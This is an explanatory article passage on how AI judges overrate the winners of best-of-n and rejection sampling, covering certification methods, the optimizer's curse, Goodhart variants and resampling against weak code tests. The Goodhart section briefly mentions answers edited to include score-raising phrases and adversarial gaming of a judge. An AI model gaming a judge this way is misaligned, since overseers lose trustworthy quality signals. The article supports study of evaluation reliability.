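# The winner's curse when AI judges pick the best of many sampled outputs

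## AI judges, selection among samples, and certified agreement

An AI judge is a model that scores, compares or approves the outputs of another model in place of a human. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use judges because human reading is slow and expensive, and because a summary or a piece of medical advice has no answer key that a simple program could check it against. Developers can also use a judge to select outputs, by having an LLM produce many answers to one prompt and using only the answer the judge scores highest. The judge's rate of agreement with humans on these selected answers can differ from its rate on answers in general, mainly because of the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest of several noisy estimates to exceed the true value of the thing it estimates.

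### What a judge puts out

Some judges are ordinary LLMs given the user's request, one or more answers, and grading instructions. Others are reward models, which output a single number. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers labeled with the one people preferred, until the preferred answer tends to get the higher number. A reward model usually gives no written reasons, as *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes, and its criteria come from its training data, so nobody can look them up in a prompt.

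Either kind of judge can deliver a score, a comparison between answers, or a pass or fail. Comparison is the well-studied form, though RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* points out that it has limited use where there is no second answer to compare with. The forms also convert into one another. Scores give a ranking, and a series of comparisons gives a winner by knockout tournament. A pass or fail becomes a score if one reads off the probability that the judge assigns to the word "yes", a trick that *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) traces to work on mathematics and code. Or the judge can give many small verdicts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, attach a list of weighted criteria to each medical or scientific question, get a True or False on every criterion, and compute

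score = (total weight of the criteria marked True) / (total of the positive weights).

The form of the verdict affects selection because coarse verdicts produce ties. If six of eight answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied, and the six tie for first place. Zhang and colleagues found that rating each criterion from 0 to 10 reduced ties in all eight of their settings. With the stronger of their two judges, however, the ratings matched the reference verdicts less often than True or False did. Some of the extra separation between answers is presumably noise.

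The reference label (or reference verdict) is the human judgment, or an experiment's substitute for it, against which researchers check the AI judge. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, substituted a majority vote of three stronger models. Some papers call the reference label the gold, oracle or true reward. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the judge's verdict matches the reference label. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists the need for calibration against human graders among the weaknesses of model-based grading, and agreement rates are the usual way to check that calibration.

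An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing the population it was measured on. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) found that GPT-4 agreed with humans 77.8% of the time on Chatbot Arena, a collection of real user conversations, but only 63.2% of the time on Auto-J, a benchmark that also allows ties.

### Best-of-n and rejection sampling

Best-of-n draws n outputs for a prompt (the candidates), scores each with the judge, and returns the one with the highest score (the winner). In rejection sampling, the system draws a candidate and keeps it if it meets the judge's threshold. Otherwise, it discards the candidate and often draws again until one passes. Some papers also call best-of-n "rejection sampling", but Raschka, in the newsletter *Ahead of AI*, lists them as separate methods. They do behave differently, since best-of-n always returns an output, however bad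 the candidates are, while rejection sampling can return nothing.

Filtering and best-of-n were both in regular use by 2025, most visibly in programming. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* announcement reported that the model fixed 77.2% of the 500 software bugs in the test SWE-bench Verified with one attempt at each. The figure rose to 82% when filtering and best-of-n were combined. According to R&D World, Anthropic sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke visible tests, and had an internal scoring model select among the rest. All Hands AI's *SOTA on SWE-bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* describes a similar design, in which a trained critic picked from five attempts and raised the success rate from 60.6% to 66.4%. The code editor Cursor brought the idea to ordinary users in version 2.2. When several coding agents have worked on the same problem,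 a judge evaluates all the solutions, recommends one and explains the choice in a comment.

Outside programming, there is usually no test suite to filter the samples first, so the judge does all the selection. In *StoryAlign* (2026), a reward model picks the best of 16 stories written from one premise. Zhang and colleagues apply best-of-n to medical and scientific questions and report that it improves the answers.

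Developers also use rejection sampling to filter training data. They draw many outputs, keep those the judge passes, and train the next model on them, so the judge's mistakes can end up in that model as well as in a single answer.

More samples help only if the judge can find the good one. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites work showing that, in fields where a program can check correctness, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in the batch rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. The survey adds that having a correct answer in the batch doesn't ensure that it gets selected.

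### How to certify a judge

Because the selection depends entirely on the judge, it would help to have more than an average agreement rate from a benchmark. A certificate is a statistical guarantee, computed from labelled examples, that agreement is at least a stated level with stated confidence. *Trust or Escalate* introduced the certificates relevant here, and its main idea is to let the judge abstain.

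Each case x consists of a prompt and two answers. The judge picks the better answer and gives a confidence c(x) between 0 and 1. The method returns the judge's verdict only if c(x) reaches a threshold λ. Before the method looks for λ, the user sets α, the tolerable rate of disagreement with the human majority, and δ, the tolerable chance that the certificate is wrong.

It starts from a calibration set, typically a few hundred cases with human labels. For each λ, n(λ) is the number of calibration cases whose confidence is at least λ. The observed disagreement rate is the number of disagreements among those cases divided by n(λ).

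The observed rate could be low by luck, so the method replaces it with an upper bound. If the true disagreement rate above the threshold is R, the number of disagreements in n(λ) cases follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n(λ) tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability R. The bound is the largest R that would still produce a count this low with probability at least δ:

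R⁺(λ) = sup { R : P( Bin(n(λ), R) ≤ observed disagreements ) ≥ δ }.

Suppose 100 calibration cases clear the threshold, and α and δ are both 10%. With 5 disagreements, the bound is about 9.1%, so the threshold passes. A sixth disagreement raises the bound to just over 10%, so the threshold fails even though the observed disagreement rate is only 6%. Statisticians call this bound exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than a large-sample approximation.

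A low threshold λ gives more verdicts and usually more errors, so the user wants the lowest one that is still safe. But if the user tests a hundred thresholds and keeps the lowest that passes, each test is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy, divides δ by the number of tests, which makes each test very strict. Jung and colleagues instead use fixed-sequence testing. They start at the strictest threshold, for example 0.999, move down in a fixed order, and stop as soon as a bound exceeds α. They then use the last threshold that passed, written λ̂.

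This works without dividing δ because, to end on a threshold whose true disagreement rate is above α, the search must first pass the highest such threshold on the list. That single test passes a bad threshold with probability at most δ. The drawback is that an early failure ends the search. At α = δ = 10%, a threshold needs at least 22 cases to pass even with no disagreements, so the first threshold on the list must already admit that many.

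The result is the following statement, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set:

P( judge agrees with the human majority | c(x) ≥ λ̂ ) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee doesn't require c(x) to be a good measure of confidence, but with a poor one the judge abstains most of the time. The obvious measure, the probability that the judge assigns to its own verdict, was badly inflated, so Jung and colleagues built another. They show the judge a few example decisions from each of several human annotators, have it predict each annotator's verdict on the new case, and average the predictions. For GPT-4 on one benchmark, this cut the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 0.217 to 0.095. The "escalate" in the paper's title refers to a chain of judges, in which a case goes to a more expensive judge when a cheaper one's confidence is too low. Each judge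 has its own threshold and an equal share of δ.

Their main test used TL;DR, a dataset of short summaries of online posts with several human opinions on each pair. The target was 90% agreement with δ at 10%. They calibrated on 500 examples and repeated this over 1,000 random splits of the data. The chain of judges gave a verdict on 55.7% of test cases (its coverage), and those verdicts reached the 90% target in 90.8% of the splits, about as often as the theory requires. GPT-4 never reached the target when it judged every case. Setting GPT-4's threshold from the observed rate, without the binomial bound, gave slightly more coverage (57.7%) but met the target in only 47.5% of splits, as one might expect from a rule that leaves no margin for sampling error.

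To meet the guarantee, the judge abstains on a little under half of the cases, and the cases it does rule on are the easier ones. On Chatbot Arena, human annotators agreed with one another less on the cases where the judge abstained (81.5%) than on those where it ruled (90.2%).

### Successors in 2026

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) extends the method from preferences to facts and adds a step before the judge abstains. The judge reads a question and a proposed answer, then returns True or False. If it is too uncertain, the system runs a web search, adds the top three results to the prompt and runs the judge again, with a second threshold for this pass. At a tolerated error of 20%, the small open model Qwen3-8B ruled on 7% of answers to NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, without search and 82% with the search step.

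The main results, including the 82% coverage, do not correct for how the system chose its two thresholds. It searches a large grid for the pair with the most coverage, which is the kind of search that fixed-sequence testing was meant to control. With a correction that makes the guarantee valid for the chosen pair, coverage falls to 5%. Badshah and colleagues reply that the correction is far too strict, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases, and that the observed error rates stayed within the target without it. Their reply is reasonable, but it leaves the 82% as an experimental finding, and only the 5% is certified. The search results included in the second prompt also do not explain the whole gain. On HotpotQA, a harder set of questions, running that prompt with the results left blank raised coverage from 5% to 57%, compared with 74% when they were included. The reference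 labels came from another language model, which compared each answer with a known correct one, so agreement here means agreement with that model.

In *SCOPE*, another successor, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) show the judge each pair in both orders and average the results, which reduces the effect of position bias. Their error bound holds on average over calibration sets, which is a weaker guarantee than a bound that holds with 90% probability for the particular set used. In a further successor, *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) have the judge pick one favourite among 5, 10 or 20 answers instead of comparing pairs, and find that confidence predicts agreement less well as the list grows.

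### What the guarantee covers

The formula in *Trust or Escalate* is conditional on the judge being confident, c(x) ≥ λ̂. It also assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the calibration set. As Badshah and colleagues explain in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, changing the task, the judge, or the model that writes the answers therefore calls for a new calibration.

In practice, some changes do little harm, and a change in which chatbots wrote the answers appears to be one of them. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from another. The agreement target held in more than 90% of splits at every level they tried, though coverage at the 85% target fell from 63.2% to 55.4%.

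Selection is another sort of change, because the judge itself causes it. In neither study had the judge picked the answers beforehand. Jung and colleagues used existing pairs, and Badshah and colleagues generated a single answer per question, so there was no contest to win. A developer who certifies a judge on such data and then uses it to run best-of-n wants to know something else:

P( judge agrees with the reference label | c(x) ≥ λ̂ and the output won ).

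The certificate gives no useful lower bound on the judge's agreement on selected outputs. Suppose a pass-or-fail judge has a valid 90% certificate for random candidates, the system draws 16 candidates per prompt, and the judge is confident about all of them. Winners make up only 6.25% of the verdicts, so the judge could be wrong about every winner and still reach 90% overall agreement by being right about 96% of the losers. No real judge is likely to err this way, but the certificate does not rule it out. A guarantee for selected outputs requires labels on selected outputs or a further assumption about how the judge errs.

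## Why the highest-scored output is usually overrated

Ordinary random error is enough to make a judge overrate winners, because the candidate with the highest score tends to be one whose error happened to be in its favour. This happens even if the judge is no worse at scoring winners than at scoring other candidates. Companies bidding for oil leases ran into the same effect decades before people used language models to grade answers.

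### Oil leases and jars of coins

In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why the industry had earned so little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Thaler (1988) sets out their argument in *The Winner's Curse*. Suppose companies are bidding for a tract of seabed that is worth the same amount to all of them, which economists call a common-value auction. Nobody knows the amount, so each company asks its own experts. Their estimates are right on average but vary widely, since it is hard to tell how much oil a tract holds. The companies with the highest estimates tend to bid the most, so the winner is usually a company whose experts guessed too high.

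The winner may lose money by paying more than the tract is worth, or it may make a profit and still be disappointed because the tract is worth less than its experts estimated. Only the disappointment applies to best-of-n, because nobody pays for an answer in proportion to its score.

The winner of an auction can overpay even when the bidders' estimates are too low on average. Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins or paper clips, each jar worth $8, to business students in Boston. The students' average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid over 48 auctions was $10.01.

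Real auctions are harder to interpret. Thaler cites Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen, who studied 1,223 leases in the Gulf and found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau analysed the same sales with different assumptions about oil prices and discount rates, and found that the firms made money. Even so, 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by scaling all their bids down.

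More bidders make the problem worse. Capen and colleagues wrote that a company may feel fine about beating two or three others for a tract, then asked, "But how should he feel if he won against 50 others?" Their answer was "Ill." *On Competitive Bidding* later formally modeled their claim that the highest bidder tends to have overvalued the prize, and showed that it holds much more generally.

### A proof that needs no auction

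In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler showed that the winner's curse doesn't require bidding. Anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler called this the optimizer's curse.

Applied to best-of-n, the argument goes as follows. Candidate i has true quality q_i, and the judge gives it the score s_i. The scores are unbiased if, for every candidate, the average of s_i over the judge's random errors equals q_i. Let w be the winner and let b be the candidate with the highest true quality, which may or may not be the same one. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives the proof in one line:

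s_w − q_w ≥ s_w − q_b ≥ s_b − q_b.

The left-hand step holds because b has the highest quality, so q_b ≥ q_w. The right-hand step holds because w has the highest score, so s_w ≥ s_b. The true qualities alone determine which candidate is b, so s_b − q_b averages to zero over the judge's errors. The overstatement, s_w − q_w, is at least as large, so its average cannot be negative. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that this average is zero only if the judge is certain to pick the best candidate.

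The proof assumes that the scores are unbiased and on the same scale as quality. A reward model's raw scale is arbitrary, so a developer would first have to convert its scores into units of quality. Beyond being unbiased, the errors can have any shape or size, and they need not be independent across candidates.

The middle term in the proof lets us compare the winner's score with the quality of the truly best candidate, whereas the overstatement is the difference between that score and the winner's own quality. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies companies that run an experiment and then deploy the treatment with the best result. It calls the first difference the global bias and the second the selective bias. The selective bias is larger by q_b − q_w, the quality lost by failing to pick the best candidate. The selective bias is the relevant one for someone about to use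 the winner.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of which is overstatement because the chosen option is worth nothing. The average overstatement is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four, and 1.54 with ten. With thirty options it is about 2, according to a textbook passage in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

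The score of the chosen option is most overstated when the options are equally good, though in that case it doesn't matter which one is picked. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1 instead, the average overstatement falls to 0.54 and the best option wins 73% of the time. At −2, 0 and 2, the overstatement is 0.21 and the best option wins 92% of the time. The 2006 paper reported much smaller overstatements for these cases (0.22 and 0.05) because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. The curse therefore fades more slowly as the options move apart than the 2006 paper suggested.

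The winner's curse also shrinks when the errors are positively correlated. Suppose two options have equal value, and each estimate is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the selected estimate is half a point too high on average. If the two estimates always err in the same direction, they are always equal, and the average overstatement is zero. Only errors that differ between answers can distort the choice among them, so a judge that overrates every answer to a prompt by the same amount does not affect which one is selected.

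### Quality plus noise

When all options are worth the same, there is nothing to gain from selection. A more realistic model lets the candidates for a prompt differ in quality:

score = quality + error,

where quality and error are independent, and both follow normal distributions with mean zero. A quality of zero therefore means an average candidate.

To find the quality one should expect from a given score, take the leftover quality − k × score, and choose the constant k so that the leftover is uncorrelated with the score. Because the error is independent of quality, the covariance of quality and score is just Var(quality), while the variance of the score is Var(quality) + Var(error). The covariance of the leftover with the score is therefore

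Var(quality) − k × (Var(quality) + Var(error)),

which is zero when

k = Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

In this model, uncorrelated quantities are also independent, so the leftover averages zero whatever the score is. Hence

E(quality | score) = k × score.

Statisticians call this shrinkage because k is less than 1 and pulls the score toward the average. If both variances are 1, then k is 1/2, and a candidate that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. The 1/2 also follows from symmetry, since quality and error with equal variances play identical roles in the sum and must each account for half of it on average.

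The same k applies to the winner, because each candidate in best-of-n has its own quality, and once the winner's score is known, the losers' scores add no information about the winner's quality. A score of 3 implies an expected quality of 1.5 whether the candidate beat three others or sixty-three. In the oil auction, by contrast, the bidders all estimate a single value, so a company that learns of fifty lower estimates should lower its own. In best-of-n, the overstatement grows with n only because winning scores get higher.

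How much higher depends on the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists this as 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.34 for n = 64. With both variances at 1, the score has a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's mean score is √2 times these values.

| Candidates (n) | Winner's mean score | Winner's mean quality | Mean overstatement | Mean quality of the truly best candidate |
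|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 2.34 |

As the number of candidates rises from 4 to 64, both the overstatement and the winner's quality more than double. Someone who took the score at face value would be far too optimistic about the best of 64, but would still have a better output than the best of 16. Gelman (2026) makes the same distinction for decision trees in the blog post *The optimizer's curse*. An analyst who picks the better-looking option at each branch and then adds up the expected payoffs makes sensible picks given the information, but gets a total that is too high.

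The gains get smaller as n grows. Going from 4 to 16 candidates adds 0.52 to the winner's quality, and quadrupling again to 64 adds 0.41. A perfect judge would do better at every n (see the last column of the table). The noisy judge gets about 71% of the perfect judge's improvement over a random candidate whether n is 4 or 64. This steady improvement depends on the errors being normally distributed, and it can stall if they have heavier tails.

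The judge's accuracy matters more than the table suggests, and a less accurate judge can give a higher score to a worse winner. Suppose two judges each pick from 16 candidates, one with an error variance of 1/4 and the other with an error variance of 3. The accurate judge's winner has a mean score of 1.97 and a mean quality of 1.58. The noisy judge's winner has a mean score of 3.53 and a mean quality of 0.88. A developer who compared the judges by their winners' scores would therefore choose the noisy one.

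Rejection sampling has the same problem. If both variances are 1 and the bar is a score of 1, the candidates that pass have a mean score of 1.83 but a mean quality of 0.92, slightly below the bar. Raising the bar to 3 lets only 1.7% of candidates through. Their mean quality is 1.75, which is much higher than before but further below the bar.

### Whether this is Goodhart's law

Writers on AI alignment usually treat this effect as a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) divides proxy failures into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial types. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines these more formally.

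Regressional Goodhart is the part of the failure caused by selecting for noise along with the true goal. Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy as the goal plus normal noise and select options whose proxy value reaches a threshold, which amounts to rejection sampling. They consider this effect unavoidable, since any inexact measure includes some noise. Garrabrant also thinks it is by far the most benign of the four types of Goodhart effect, because the option with the highest proxy value is still the best choice.

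His examples come from basketball. The regressional example is that height helps, but a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably not play as well as the best player, who was 6′3″. Extremal Goodhart occurs at values so unusual that the old relationship no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk. Causal Goodhart means changing the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, as when someone takes up basketball in order to grow taller. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when aspiring professionals lie about their height because they know that scouts look at it.

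The normal model contains no extremal Goodhart, because k is the same at every score. Garrabrant produces it by taking a goal and a proxy that are correlated and jointly normal, then discarding every point outside a large circle. At first, drawing more samples and keeping the one with the highest proxy value also improves the goal. With enough samples, however, the winner lies near the point on the circle where the proxy is largest, and there the goal is only average. The counterpart for an AI judge would be an answer so unlike the judge's training examples that a high score no longer indicates quality. Sampling more candidates makes such an answer more likely to appear.

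According to Garrabrant, causal Goodhart disappears if one only samples and selects, so best-of-n alone does not cause it, but editing an answer to include phrases that raise its score would. Adversarial Goodhart requires a person or model with other goals and a reason to make bad answers score well.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, argues that regressional Goodhart does not belong in the taxonomy. If taller basketball players are better on average at every height, height is as good a guide among seven-footers as among everyone else. Selecting on height does not make it a worse measure than it already was, so no regularity has collapsed. People cannot perfectly optimize what they cannot perfectly measure, and the reply proposes reserving the term for failures beyond that irreducible error.

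The normal model largely supports this. An extra point of score predicts an extra half point of quality at the top of the range, just as it does in the middle. In a comment on the post, Manheim mainly referred to the later paper, which he said admits some of these points and addresses others. A better reply starts from the post's parenthetical concession that a correlation usually falls when one looks at only part of the range. With both variances at 1, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 among all candidates but 0.31 among those that score above 3. The average error also rises, from zero for random candidates to 1.25 for the best of 16. A developer could easily make the mistake of measuring the correlation and average error on random outputs and relying on those figures for selected ones.

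So the answer depends on which relationship one cares about. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, and a correlation that drops by more than half seems close enough to qualify. The objection is still right that a developer who only wants the best available answer loses nothing by trusting the ranking, but a developer who treats the winner's score as a measure of its quality will be wrong by a predictable amount.

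### Shrinking the scores

Since the amount is predictable, one can subtract it. Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The analyst first states a prior, meaning a distribution for the true values before seeing any estimates, and then a distribution for the errors. Bayes' rule combines these with the estimates to give the expected true value of every option, and the analyst picks the option for which that is highest. In the normal model, the result for each candidate is

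adjusted score = average quality + k × (score − average quality),

where average quality means the average over all candidates, not just the ones in the batch.

Selecting the winner does not bias its adjusted score, because that score is already the output's expected quality given all the scores. The winner is chosen from the scores alone, so knowing which output won adds no information. For any set of scores, the winner's expected quality therefore equals its adjusted score, and averaging over all possible sets gives an expected overstatement of exactly zero.

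Smith and Winkler, quoted by a commenter under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, describe the issue as one of "proper conditioning". The raw scores are unbiased given the true qualities, but the chooser sees only the scores. The adjusted scores are unbiased given that information.

If the judge is equally noisy on every candidate, k is the same for all of them, so the adjustment preserves their order and the system returns the same output as before. The adjustment still gives a better estimate of its quality, which is useful when the winner has to be compared with something outside the batch, such as a minimum standard or an answer written by a person. In the example with k at 1/2 and an average quality of zero, a developer who wants every accepted output to have an expected quality of at least 1 must accept only outputs that score at least 2.

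When some scores are noisier than others, adjusting for the noise can change which candidate wins. Suppose the judge scores candidate A several times and averages the results, leaving an error variance of 1/4, but scores candidate B only once, with an error variance of 4. If the variance of quality is 1, k is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Multiplying by k turns a score of 1.5 for A into 1.2 and a score of 2.5 for B into 0.5, so A should win.

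Another comment under the same post gives an example with boxes of gold coins. The label on one box reads 50 and is practically exact. The labels on nine others are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of them reads 60. Someone going by the labels would choose the box marked 60 and get only 45 coins, because all nine boxes hold 45. A noisy estimate is more likely to be very high, so picking the highest estimate favors options with noisy estimates.

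Picking by adjusted scores is never worse on average than picking by raw scores if the prior is right. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves this in one line and notes that Smith and Winkler did not address it explicitly. An output's adjusted score is its expected quality, and the Bayesian rule picks the output with the highest adjusted score.

The proviso about the prior is serious. If the variances of quality and error are both 1, but an analyst believes the variance of quality is 4, the analyst will use a k of 0.8 instead of 0.5. For the best of 16, the mean adjusted score is then 2.00 while the mean quality is still 1.25, so more than half of the original overstatement remains. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* predicts mistakes in this direction, because people who don't know the true spread tend to choose a prior that is too wide. Ben-Haim goes further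 and questions where the distributions come from. He prefers a rule that does without them and picks the option that can tolerate the largest error and still meet a minimum requirement.

That worry is more serious for a business investment than for an AI judge. A developer can sample a thousand candidates, have people label a few hundred, and estimate both variances from the results, whereas an executive weighing a single project can't draw a thousand similar projects and look up how they turned out. The developer's estimates are better than a guess, though they will be rough and apply only to similar prompts and the same judge.

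A second judge can also provide an unbiased estimate of the winner's value without any prior. Garrabrant suggests using one proxy to choose and another, with independent errors, to estimate the value of the choice. Machine-learning researchers do the same when they evaluate a model on test data they did not use to select it. Selecting on the first judge's score does not favour candidates that the second judge overrates, so the second judge's score for the winner is unbiased. The drawback is that the second judge's information is not used to choose the winner.

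It is hard to find AI judges whose errors are independent, since two models trained on similar preference data may well overrate the same answers. If each judge has an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second judge overrates the first judge's pick from 16 outputs by 0.62 on average, half as much as the first judge does. A human rating of the winner is a safer second estimate, as long as the person has not seen the judge's score.

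## When agreement on random outputs overstates agreement on selected ones

A judge's agreement rate can be much higher on random outputs than on the outputs a system ends up using, but it can also be lower. The direction depends largely on how common good outputs are, which is easiest to see with a judge that only passes or fails each output.

### How common good outputs are

Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of good outputs and 90% of bad ones. Its agreement rate on random outputs is then 90%, whatever share of them is good. If 200 of 1,000 outputs are good, the judge passes 180 of them and 80 of the 800 bad ones, so 69% of the 260 outputs it passes are good. If only 20 of the 1,000 are good, it passes 18 of them and 98 of the 980 bad ones, so just 16% of the outputs it passes are good, even though its agreement rate on random outputs is still 90%.

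The judge has called every passed output good, so its agreement rate on passed outputs is simply the share of them that are good. If a is the judge's accuracy and g is the share of good outputs before selection,

agreement on passed outputs = ag / (ag + (1 − a)(1 − g)).

Agreement on passed outputs is below overall agreement, a, exactly when g < ag + (1 − a)(1 − g). Subtracting ag from both sides leaves (1 − a)g < (1 − a)(1 − g), and dividing by 1 − a leaves g < 1 − g, which means that fewer than half of the outputs are good. Because a cancels, this threshold is the same for a 60% judge and a 99% judge. When more than half of the outputs are good, agreement is higher on passed outputs than overall. For example, if 80% of outputs are good, the 90% judge is right about 97% of those it passes.

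Real judges are rarely equally accurate on good and bad outputs. Let t be the share of good outputs the judge passes and f the share of bad outputs it passes. Overall agreement is a weighted average of agreement on passed outputs and agreement on failed ones, so the passed outputs fall below the average exactly when they fall below the failed ones. Writing both rates as odds and rearranging gives

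g / (1 − g) < √( f(1 − f) / (t(1 − t)) ).

For the 90% judge the right-hand side is 1, which gives the one-half rule again. A lenient judge raises the threshold above one half. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used stored verdicts from eight LLM judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On average, the judges accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones. At those rates, agreement is lower on accepted answers than on all answers when fewer than about 66% of the answers are correct. About 78% of these answers were correct, so selection raised agreement from 83% on all answers to 87% on accepted ones.

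Harder questions give the opposite result. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) used 414 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, that the small model Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly less than 30% of the time, and 12% of the time on average. The judge was a reward model with its threshold set to accept 5% of wrong answers, and it accepted only about 3% of correct ones. Its agreement rate on random answers was therefore about 84%, almost all of it from rejecting wrong answers. With two attempts per question, the system accepted a correct answer on 0.8% of the questions and a wrong one on 7.9%. Only about 9% of the accepted answers were right, which is worse than the 12% expected from picking answers at random. The same reward model did better on hard MATH-500 problems, where the system accepted a correct answer on 12.6% of the questions and a wrong one on 7.2%.

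A judge can reach 84% agreement even when its acceptances are worthless. A judge that rejected everything would have reached 88% on the same GPQA questions.

### Redrawing until something passes

Rejection sampling adds a second effect because the system often draws again after the judge rejects an output. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with 50% of outputs good, and half are hard, with 2% good. The judge is still right 90% of the time on every kind of output. A single draw passes with probability 0.5 on an easy prompt and 0.116 on a hard one, and the system stops at the first output that passes.

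| Draws allowed | Prompts with a good accepted output | Prompts with a bad accepted output | Prompts with nothing accepted | Good share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 7% | 69% | 76% |
| 4 | 45% | 21% | 34% | 68% |
| 16 | 52% | 41% | 7% | 56% |
| No limit | 53% | 47% | 0% | 53% |

Agreement on random outputs is 90% in every row because the judge and the model stay the same, but the mix of prompts behind the accepted outputs changes. Hard prompts supply 19% of accepted outputs with one draw and 46% with sixteen, because a hard prompt that keeps failing gives the judge more chances to accept a bad output.

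The fall has nothing to do with later draws being less trustworthy. Iyengar proves that, for one prompt and independent draws, the probability of ending up with a good accepted output within N draws is

(good share of accepted outputs) × (1 − (1 − s)^N),

where s is the probability that a single draw passes. The first factor doesn't contain N. It is 90% on an easy prompt and 16% on a hard one, at the first draw and at the sixteenth. A developer who examined any one prompt would see no decline at all.

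This also limits what a certificate can guarantee. Suppose a developer used the method of Jung and colleagues to certify 75% agreement on outputs that passed at the first draw. Redrawing adds hard prompts, so later cases would no longer match the calibration set. Even if the 75% figure were valid for one draw, it could be badly wrong for sixteen.

Best-of-n returns an output for every prompt, so the mix of prompts stays at half and half, but agreement still falls. If the system draws 16 candidates and picks at random among those the judge passes (or among all of them if none passes), the judge is right about the winner 59% of the time. Selection still doubles the share of good outputs, from 26% with one draw to 52%.

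Best-of-n can lower agreement even when all prompts are equally difficult. On the hard prompts alone, agreement falls from 90% on random outputs to about 27% on outputs picked as the best of 16. The decline under redrawing occurs only when prompts differ in difficulty, but real prompts differ a lot. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B solves an average MATH benchmark problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

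### Resampling code against weak tests

The best-known study of redrawing is *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*. It used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks in which each task has a few tests. These original tests acted as the judge, and the much larger test sets in the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, supplied the reference label. One task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A program that also truncated every number to an integer passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

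Passing programs from weaker models were wrong more often than passing programs from stronger ones. This limits how accurate redrawing can be, since even unlimited attempts only produce a program that passes, which may still be wrong. For several weaker models, this limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt.

The share of accepted programs that were wrong also rose with the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues say this seems surprising at first, because each attempt is independent of the last, and they attribute it to how difficulty varied across tasks. Most tasks were either easy or very hard for a given model. The easy tasks dropped out within a few attempts, and wrong programs were more common on the tasks that remained. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gradual for the Code Llama models, and they could not explain the difference.

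When the harm from accepting a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of accepting a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison, even if computation was not counted. Similarly, for the invented prompts above, it is best to stop after three draws if the harm from accepting a bad output equals the benefit of accepting a good one.

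An appendix to the paper fits a two-type model to Llama 3.1 8B. In the fitted model, 58% of tasks are easy, with 87% of programs correct, and 42% are hard, with 13% correct. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values imply 89% agreement on random programs. Of the programs accepted at the first attempt, 84% are correct, but with no limit on attempts, only 72% of accepted programs are. The share still drops with parameters taken from real data, though by less than in the example with 50% and 2%.

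The study covers only code, and its tests never rejected a correct program, so the judge's only errors were accepting incorrect ones. An LLM judge also rejects good outputs. Those rejections alone don't lower the quality of accepted outputs on a prompt if bad outputs pass even less often than good ones, but the model has to generate more outputs before one passes.

### Later evidence on imperfect judges

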